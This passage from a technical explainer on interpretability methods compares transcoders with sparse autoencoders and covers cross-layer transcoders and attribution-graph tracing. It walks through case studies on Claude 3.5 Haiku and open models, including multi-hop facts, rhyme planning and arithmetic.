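Making features easier to connect would not be worthwhile if the features themselves became worse, so Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) and two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion). They trained SAEs on the outputs of an MLP layer and transcoders to predict the same outputs, using several sparsity penalties for each. Then they replaced the layer's output with each dictionary's output and measured how much worse the model predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used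 it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

They also judged 50 random features of each kind from the 410-million-parameter model by reading the text that activated them most, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. They found 41 transcoder features interpretable and 1 uninterpretable, compared with 38 and 4 for the SAE. The difference of three interpretable features is too small to favour either dictionary. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features, so the transcoder may have captured more than the identity of the current token.

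For a case study, Dunefsky and colleagues chose a behaviour that other researchers had already analysed in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model favours two-digit endings above 37. The earlier work had traced much of this behaviour to one late MLP layer, layer 10, and examined it neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues built 100 such prompts, ranked the layer's neurons and the transcoder's features by how much their activations varied across the prompts, and switched off all but the top few. When fewer than 24 units were left on, the transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the neurons did. The most important features responded to a certain range of starting years and raised the probability of the years that followed.

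Performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was included, which raised the probability of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer. The transcoder therefore gave a short, readable approximation of what the layer does here, with an error that the researchers observed but had not explained. They had only a few such case studies and said that a more systematic analysis would strengthen their results.

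Paulo and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two designs again and proposed a further change. Their transcoder features received higher interpretability scores on average than SAE features, although the transcoders sometimes reconstructed less accurately. Their remedy was the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

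$$\hat{y} = c + f_1 d_1 + \dots + f_F d_F + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The matrix *W*<sub>skip</sub> starts at zero and is trained with the transcoder's other parameters. Part of an MLP layer's output is often a linear function of its input, and without the matrix the transcoder has to use features to represent that part. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), a later study built mainly on skip transcoders, summarizes the result as better reconstruction with no loss in interpretability scores. However, whatever passes through the matrix belongs to no feature, so part of the layer's output is not described in terms of concepts. That part is still easy to trace because the path is linear and the same on every prompt.

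*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. It uses a model whose MLP layers are built to output combinations of a few vectors from a fixed list, so the true dictionary is known and an SAE with enough features could represent it exactly. The transcoder still did better on every metric. This held at different sparsity levels and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, each over three training runs.

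The result is surprising because the transcoder has the harder task. The SAE only has to find a sparse code for a vector it is given, while the transcoder has to produce a vector it never receives, which means learning both what activates each unit and what the unit then adds. The transcoder kept its advantage even when its form could not match the layer's exactly. It probably does better because many dictionaries can rebuild a set of vectors, but fewer also fit the way the layer computes those vectors from its input. Ordinary language models do not have MLP layers that are sparse by design, so the advantage may differ in size there.

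Transcoders don't fix most of the other faults of SAEs. Absorption and splitting can still occur, because transcoders still have a sparsity penalty and a dictionary size that someone must choose. They also fail to reconstruct part of the layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders worsened the model's predictions about as much as SAEs did. The features cover only MLP layers, and there is no particular reason to expect that predicting a layer's output will produce better classifiers for harmful requests.

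### The same feature in many layers

Training a separate dictionary at every layer also duplicates features. A direction that layer 3 adds to the residual stream is usually still present at layer 10, so the SAEs at the layers in between will each learn a feature for it, and nothing in the dictionaries shows that these features are the same. Lindsey and colleagues designed crosscoders to address this by letting one feature represent the same content in several layers.

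PLTs predict only what each MLP layer adds, so a direction that merely persists in the residual stream does not produce copies. But when several layers add the same information, the PLT at each of those layers needs its own feature for it. In many models, the residual stream vector grows exponentially in length from layer to layer, as Ameisen and colleagues observed in their own research model. Each layer divides this vector by a measure of its size before using it, so information from an early layer shrinks relative to everything else unless later layers add it again.

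Their example is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With PLTs, the trace included a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. A reader has to check each one to learn that nothing new happened between them. If a single PLT in the chain lacks the feature, the trace stops there. With a CLT, a few features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

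Ameisen and colleagues also suspected that several MLP layers sometimes carry out one computational step together. They called this cross-layer superposition, by analogy with a concept spread over many neurons. On this view, repeated amplification is only the extreme case, and a dictionary confined to one layer will split a single step into parts.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the features follow the order in which the model runs. A crosscoder feature can read from several layers at once, so its activation may depend on things the model computes only after the feature first has an effect.

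The CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained has the following form, with *f* again standing for activations:

$$f^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}$$

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\left\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\|\, f_i^{\ell}\right)$$

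The symbols are as follows:

- *L* is the number of layers, *N* is the number of features per layer, and *ℓ* and *ℓ′* are layer numbers.
- *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the original model's residual stream at layer *ℓ*, *y<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the output of the original MLP there, and *ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the CLT's reconstruction of that output.
- *f<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the list of activations of the features at layer *ℓ*, and *f<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>* is the activation of feature *i* in that list.
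- *W<sub>enc</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>* is a matrix that holds the encoder vectors of the features at layer *ℓ*.
- *W<sub>dec</sub><sup>ℓ′→ℓ</sup>* holds the decoder vectors with which features at layer *ℓ′* write to the MLP output of layer *ℓ*.
- *W<sub>dec,i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>* is all the decoder vectors of feature *i* at layer *ℓ* joined end to end into one long vector, and the double bars mean a vector's length.
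- λ sets the price of activity, and *c* sets how quickly the penalty levels off.
- JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.

Training minimises the sum of the last two quantities. The main novelty is in the second equation, where the reconstruction of a layer's output sums contributions from features at that layer and every earlier one. A PLT would keep only the term in which *ℓ′* equals *ℓ*.

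The tanh function is nearly linear for small values and flattens out as it approaches 1. Under the older penalty, a feature with an activation of 4 is penalized twice as much as one with an activation of 2, so training pushes activations below the level that accurate reconstruction requires. Under the tanh penalty, all clearly active features are penalized nearly equally, so the total approximates the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with tanh did modestly better than the alternatives they tried, and suspected that other choices would do about as well.

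The penalty also explains why a CLT merges repeated features. Suppose that four successive layers each add a vector of length 1 for Copenhagen, and let *c* and the activations all be 1. The decoder vectors of a single CLT feature, joined end to end, have length √4 = 2:

$$\text{one cross-layer feature:}\quad \lambda \tanh(2) \approx 0.96\,\lambda$$

$$\text{four single-layer features:}\quad 4\lambda \tanh(1) \approx 3.05\,\lambda$$

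The merged feature incurs less than a third of the sparsity penalty that separate features would for the same reconstruction. This is intended when the four additions are one piece of information. But merging also lowers the penalty when the original model goes through several distinct steps, and the CLT may then take a shortcut that the model does not.

One feature's influence on another is still its activation times a fixed weight, but the weight is now a sum over all the layers that the earlier feature writes to before the later feature reads. Suppose a feature at layer 2 writes to layers 2, 3 and 4, and its decoder vectors for those layers have dot products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 with the encoder vector of a feature at layer 5. The fixed weight is then 0.6, so an activation of 2.0 contributes 1.2.

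A CLT, like a PLT, replaces only the MLP layers, so writing across layers does not address attention. It also does not remove the causes of feature splitting and absorption.

### Training results and the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a small commercial model, and on an 18-layer research model. The dictionaries started at 300,000 features in total. The largest ones came out as follows:

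| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining text only | pretraining and fine-tuning text |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The error for Haiku is almost twice as large, even though its dictionary has three times as many features and more than twice as many are active on a typical token. Larger dictionaries had lower error on both models, but the researchers also trained them for longer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from size. For Haiku, they had to raise the sparsity penalty as the dictionary grew, because otherwise the number of active features grew too.

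Including fine-tuning text in the training data for Haiku's CLT was a choice separate from the new design. Training on conversations had already helped DeepMind's SAEs, so comparing this CLT with an older SAE would mix the effects of the design and the data.

A replacement model is the original model with the output of every MLP layer swapped for a CLT's reconstruction. Attention works as before. Ameisen and colleagues ran both models on varied text passages from a public dataset. With the largest dictionary on the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time.

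This figure probably understates agreement on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The researchers sampled passages at random but kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, to leave out trivial cases. The test is also severe because they trained the CLT on activations from the original model, but inside the replacement model each layer receives vectors that already contain the errors of earlier layers. Small errors can push later inputs away from the CLT's training data, and the errors then grow.

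It is remarkable that the replacement model agrees with the original on the most likely token in half of these passages, since it replaces all the MLP neurons with at most a few hundred readable units. In the other half, the two models disagree, so a researcher cannot rely on the replacement model alone to explain why the original gave a certain answer. The tracing procedure therefore adds the missing part back as a separate error term.

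With the same number of features, CLTs matched the original model's top token more often than PLTs. CLTs also did better on reconstruction and on two tests in which Claude judged whether features were interpretable. In one, Claude saw the text that most strongly activated each of two features and had to say which feature was active on new examples. In the other, Claude saw two similar prompts and a feature that was active on only one of them, and had to pick that prompt. Graphs built from CLT features had shorter paths and fewer gaps. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than a baseline that used the model's own neurons and ignored weak activations, so a good part of the benefit comes from simply having a sparse dictionary.

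### What the change costs

Letting features write to later layers makes the dictionary much bigger. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a CLT for a 12-layer model with 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all. PLTs with as many features would have one decoder vector per feature, or 589,824. In the CLT, a first-layer feature needs 12 decoder vectors and a last-layer feature needs 1. The average is 6.5, for a total of more than 3.8 million. The number of encoder vectors is the same, so the CLT is 3.75 times as large overall. This ratio grows with the model's depth, because the average number of decoder vectors per feature is roughly half the number of layers.

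In an appendix, Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train CLTs on two open Gemma 2 models, but they did not give a figure for Haiku.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | about 3,844 hours |

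These times assume that the processor reaches half its theoretical speed. On a machine with eight H100s, the smaller run would take a little over a day and the larger one about 20 days. The larger run needs about 18 times as much computation. Three times as many tokens and two and a half times as many features account for a factor of 7.5, and the rest comes from the model's greater width and depth.

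Each estimate is for a single run, and a team rarely gets the settings right the first time. Training each transcoder or SAE in their comparison took Dunefsky and colleagues between half an hour and three and a half hours on one older processor. They also made about 200 training runs to find good settings for GPT-2 small, and none of those runs produced results for the paper. Most academic groups could not run a similar search with CLTs on a 9-billion-parameter model, so they would have to search on a smaller model or borrow settings from someone else.

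Comparing CLTs and PLTs with the same number of features favors CLTs, because each CLT feature takes more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared them at equal training compute. The CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. The researchers attributed this to CLTs needing far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute per feature. They concluded that CLTs use training compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, and probably more so.

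That comparison covers computation but leaves out engineering effort. When a team spreads training over many processors, each processor does the same amount of arithmetic for a CLT as for a PLT, but it exchanges n times as much data with the others, where n is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues had optimised their code for this and still advised others to spend more time on network operations. Skipping inactive features could in principle cut the computation for a CLT by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they had not yet written code to do this.

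Other groups have taken both routes. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published joint replications and extensions of the tracing method on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies circuits in the Qwen-3 models using existing PLTs with 163,840 features each, and notes that circuit-finding does not require CLTs. Since PLTs provide the fixed weights between features, a team with limited computing power can start with them and train a CLT only if long chains of repeated features make its traces hard to read.

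## Tracing a model's steps with an attribution graph

A transcoder's fixed weights show which features could influence one another. With 30 million features there are far too many such connections to read, and few of them matter on any one prompt. An attribution graph shows the ones that mattered for a particular output on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Choose a prompt and the output token to explain.
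2. Build a local replacement model, which matches the original model exactly on that prompt.
3. Compute the edges, meaning how much each part of the graph contributed to each later part.
4. Prune the parts that had little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
6. Form a hypothesis about the steps the model took.
7. Test the hypothesis by changing features in the original model.

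### A replacement model for a single prompt

The ordinary replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model, so a researcher who traced its steps might explain an answer the original never gave. The local replacement model avoids this by using values recorded while the original ran on the chosen prompt.

At every layer and token position, the researchers subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. If the true output is (3, 1) and the reconstruction is (2.5, 1.2), the constant is (0.5, −0.2). They also freeze the recorded attention patterns and the recorded numbers by which each layer divides its input to normalise its size. All activations and outputs then match the original model's.

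The two models agree by construction, so their agreement is not evidence that they work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Researchers can detect a difference in mechanism only when they change something and the two models respond differently.

Freezing makes influence between features linear. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier position and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Suppose a head gives the token "Dallas" a weight of 0.6. If a feature there doubles, the head copies twice as much of it, provided the weight stays at 0.6. In the original model the weight would usually change too, because it depends on the same vectors. Freezing the attention pattern removes this second effect, but it also means the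 graph cannot show why the head attended to "Dallas". Normalisation causes a similar problem because its divisor depends on all the features together, and freezing makes that divisor a constant.

The transcoder features have replaced the MLP neurons, so the only nonlinear operation left is the threshold inside each feature. The input to each threshold is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus contributions from the prompt's tokens and the error constants.

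### Computing the edges

The graph has four types of node: active features, the tokens of the prompt, errors and candidate output tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions appears as two nodes. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times a weight, and the edges into a target add up to its total input:

$$E_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

$$h_t = \sum_{s} E_{s \to t}$$

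Here *f<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of *s*, *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the virtual weight, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the input to *t* before its threshold. If the edges into a feature are 1.5, 0.4 and −0.3, its total input is 1.6, and its activation is also 1.6 if its threshold is lower than that.

The virtual weight extends the fixed weight of the previous section by adding the routes through attention. For a cross-layer transcoder it is

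$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{T} J_{s \to t}^{\,\ell}\; e_t$$

where *ℓ<sub>s</sub>* and *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* are the layers at which the two features read, *d<sub>s</sub><sup>ℓ</sup>* is the decoder vector with which *s* writes to layer *ℓ*, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is the encoder vector of *t*. The matrix *J* adds up every route from one point to the other through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The direct route has the same weight on every prompt. The routes through attention depend on the frozen patterns, so the full virtual weight holds for this prompt only.

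For example, a source feature might have an activation of 4 at an earlier token. One head gives that token a weight of 0.6 and turns the feature's decoder vector into one whose dot product with *e<sub>t</sub>* is 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. A second head has a weight of 0.1 and a dot product of −2, so it contributes 4 × 0.1 × (−2) = −0.8. The edge is therefore 0.4. The graph shows only this sum, not the two larger contributions that partly cancel.

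The edges break down a feature's input rather than its activation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, gives two reasons for this choice. The input is the exact sum of its sources' contributions, and it remains informative when the feature is inactive, because a negative total can still be split into positive and negative contributions.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. An error constant is whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The graph doesn't show what produced it, so a trace that reaches an error node stops there.

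For each target node, a program runs the model's calculation backwards to find all the edges into that node at once. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features, so for long prompts the researchers start from the output and expand only the most influential nodes. Dunefsky and colleagues had used a greedier backward search, extending each path by one step, keeping a fixed number of the strongest paths, and then merging them into a graph. Their graphs had no error nodes, so they did not show which part of the calculation was left unexplained.

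### Measuring how much the graph explains

A feature can affect the output directly or through a chain of other features. To add up all these routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They put the results into a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The influence matrix is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

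where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* contains the paths of one edge, *A*² those of two edges, and so on, and the strength of a path is the product of its edges. The sum ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards through the model. If the graph has several candidate outputs, each counts in proportion to its probability.

A reader can work out a small graph by hand. The output takes 0.8 of its input from feature F2 and 0.2 from an error. F2 takes 0.5 from feature F1 and 0.5 from another error. F1 takes all of its input from a token.

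| Node | Route to the output | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | direct | 0.8 |
| F1 | through F2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Token | through F1 and F2 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Error feeding F2 | through F2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Error feeding the output | direct | 0.2 |

Every path begins at either a token or an error, so the influences of those nodes sum to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' share:

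$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2} = 0.4$$

So 40% of the influence on the output can be followed all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score is more lenient. For each node it takes the share of the input that comes from features or tokens, and then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1:

$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1}{1 + 0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.73$$

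When a path ends in an error after several readable steps, those steps count toward the completeness score but not the replacement score.

Shorter chains lose less influence to errors. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, a chain of two steps keeps 0.8² = 64% of the influence and a chain of four keeps 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. A dictionary that needs fewer steps can therefore raise the replacement score even if it doesn't reconstruct any single layer better.

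Neither score distinguishes an edge that promotes its target from one that suppresses it, because both use absolute values. They also describe only the local replacement model, so a graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still show steps the original model does not take.

### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs compared

Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for their 18-layer research model with a CLT and with PLTs, each with 10 million features in total. They published these examples:

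| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | A phrase about contacting a patent examiner | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | The same phrase | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Each row compares two single graphs, and "average path length" is an average over the paths from tokens to output within one graph. The figures therefore illustrate the difference but do not estimate its typical size. The researchers also averaged the two scores over 260 text passages. There too, moving from PLTs to a CLT brought the largest improvement of any change in method, while adding features brought large but diminishing returns.

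In the patent example, the completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores are far apart. This would happen if one graph had longer chains than the other. If each step kept 80% of the influence, a replacement score of 0.61 would correspond to a little over two steps. At 78% per step, a score of 0.37 would correspond to four. The CLT's main advantage on this prompt seems to be that its chains have fewer steps where errors can enter.

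In the joint replication, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, using roughly equal numbers of parameters for each. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at equal sparsity, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". The researchers also tried skip transcoders, which are PLTs with an added linear path. These reconstructed GPT-2's layers better than ordinary PLTs did, but their replacement scores were no better, perhaps because the linear path also carries forward the errors of earlier layers.

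### Pruning

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its rescaled weight by the influence of its target node, and keep the edges that account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

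To measure what pruning loses, the researchers count every removed node as an error and compute the completeness score again. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes more than three quarters of them and lowers completeness by 0.17. The next cut removes only 28 more nodes but lowers completeness by another 0.12. The researchers chose the default thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary, so anyone who relies on a pruned graph should check whether the conclusion still holds with looser thresholds.

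Training a sparser transcoder can also make the graph smaller. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that combining this with pruning worked better than relying on either alone. They recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should show, then pruning the rest.

### Labels and supernodes

A person then has to work out what the remaining features represent. Features in early layers mostly respond to particular tokens, and features in late layers mostly promote particular tokens as the next output, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. To label one, a researcher looks at the text that activates it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

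Several features often play the same role. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings or contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features send positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers merge them into a supernode, a group of nodes treated as one unit. To choose its members, they look for features that promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction.

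Researchers choose groups based on the claim they want to examine, and another person might group the nodes differently. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work of grouping by hand. Grouping also hides detail. A supernode may include a polysemantic feature if one of the feature's meanings fits, and the simplified diagrams in publications leave out many features the researchers considered necessary but uninteresting, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem.

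### Testing a hypothesis in the original model

If the finished diagram shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes an output token, then suppressing A in the original model should weaken B and C and make the token less likely.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, which complicates the test. Adding or subtracting its decoder vectors at each layer as the model runs could count the same effect twice, because layer 3's output may already be a result of layer 2's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers and calculate in advance each MLP output in that range with the feature changed. They hold the outputs at those values and let the original model run freely from the end of the range. Attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

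This design almost guarantees that some predictions come true. A's direct effect on B depends on fixed vectors and frozen attention, so B will weaken whether or not the graph is faithful to the model. The informative results are the later ones, for C and the output.

Setting a feature to zero often changes too little, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. They suspect stronger changes are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. But a strong intervention may put the model into a state that normal text would never produce, which makes a successful result somewhat harder to interpret.

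### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the CLT with 30 million features. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model could instead have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text.

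The researchers traced the output "Austin" backwards and grouped the features into supernodes. One group responded to Dallas and another to Texas. A third responded to the word "capital", a fourth promoted the names of capitals in general ("say a capital"), and a fifth promoted "Austin" in particular ("say Austin"). The graph contained these paths:

- "Dallas" excites "Texas", which excites "say Austin".
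- "Capital" excites "say a capital", which also excites "say Austin".
- A shortcut leads from "Dallas" towards "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

So the graph supports both accounts: the model appears to reason in two steps and to use a memorised association at the same time.

The team settled the labels and groups before running any interventions. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals. These results fit two separate paths that meet at "say Austin".

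The researchers then tried to replace the middle step. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with California features and the output "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento" there too. Similar swaps worked with other places, but places other than U.S. states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly.

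The swap is the strongest evidence here. If the model had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together, there would be no reason to expect "Sacramento". The swap shows that the model can go from a state to its capital in this prompt, and that this step can decide the answer. It does not show how much the original answer, "Austin", depended on the step through Texas and how much on the shortcut.

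### Rhymes, unknown names and sums

In another case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the second line began. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than improvising until the end of the line and only then looking for one. The rabbit features also contributed to the choice of "like" earlier in the line. Suppressing these features led the model towards a line that could end in "habit".

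Steering these features changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line-break token. In a test on 25 poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

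A second case study concerns how the model avoids making things up. Claude said it had no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays, but answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. The graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and that features for known people and known answers suppress it. A made-up name doesn't activate those suppressing features, so Claude declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Claude named an apparently random sport.

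The same mechanism may explain a mistake Claude made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, although it did not have the answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made it refuse to answer. But contrary to prediction, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. Many of the successful interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

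This case also required a change to the procedure, because a standard graph shows only active features, and what matters on the Jordan prompt is that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Someone looking only at that prompt would probably have missed them, but the researchers found them by comparing the two prompts. They then traced what was suppressing the features on the Jordan prompt.

Features are easier to see clearly in arithmetic because researchers can check each one against every possible sum. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph put the total at roughly 92 and another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, changing only the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the traced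 steps.

The researchers chose the published cases from their successes, and they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates on certain prompts but not how common it is.

### Replications on open models

Outsiders cannot run these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because they cannot access its internal activations or its transcoder. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced the release of circuit-tracer, a library for use on open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research built an interface to it on Neuronpedia. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the library was created because the existing tools for finding, displaying and checking circuits were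 complex and scattered over several packages.

The first version of *circuit-tracer* covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, now also lists transcoders for Qwen-3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Most of these are PLTs. The main tutorial runs on a free online processor, so tracing a prompt costs very little once someone else has trained the transcoder.

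The replications reproduced the Dallas result on Gemma 2 2B. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that, given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, along with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. This is good evidence that the finding does not depend on one company's model or code. It is weaker evidence about the method, because the replications share its assumptions and several of its developers took part.

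Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that earlier research had already analyzed. The team trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and traced "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. The most influential features promoted larger numbers, as the earlier analysis of neurons had led the team to expect. But some promoted much the same numbers whatever the starting year, and another was active only for starting years between 06 and 14, whereas the known neurons adjust to the starting year over the whole range. One surprising feature detected odd starting years and promoted even answers, which doesn't help with this task.

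The difference may come partly from the training objective, since a sparse dictionary favours features that are active on few inputs. It may also come from the prompts. Goodfire selected its features using a single starting year, so features that specialise in other years could not appear in the graph, whereas the earlier study combined results from many prompts.

Researchers have only partly reproduced the rhyme planning in open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words that come before (backward planning). The study looked for both in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

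The models met both conditions on an easy task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it can output "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably. When it succeeded, its graph contained features for "accountant" that fed into features for the article, and setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying such features by five helped models that had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

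Couplets gave a weaker result. When the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and activated those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this intervention, they rhymed about 60% of the time, so the effect is substantial and is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it easier to reach, so there was little sign of the backward planning found in Claude. The researchers attribute such differences mainly to scale, since planning improved with size within the Qwen-3 family. The Claude and Qwen-3 experiments also used different transcoders and tests, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

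Other groups have applied the procedure beyond text. Besides *DifFRACT*'s work on image generation, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained PLTs on a Gemma 3 model that accepts images. Human experts derived the final circuits from its graphs.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues repeatedly ran into two obstacles in their own tracing. An attribution graph records one run, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, error nodes were also so common that they could not follow the important paths.

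## Checking which faults were removed, kept or added

The error nodes that block so many traces come from a fault SAEs also had, the failure to reconstruct part of a model's activity. The redesign makes the missing part visible but does not recover it. The other SAE faults need the same check, since a graph may be easier to read only because the method now leaves something out.

### Steps of computation and repeated features

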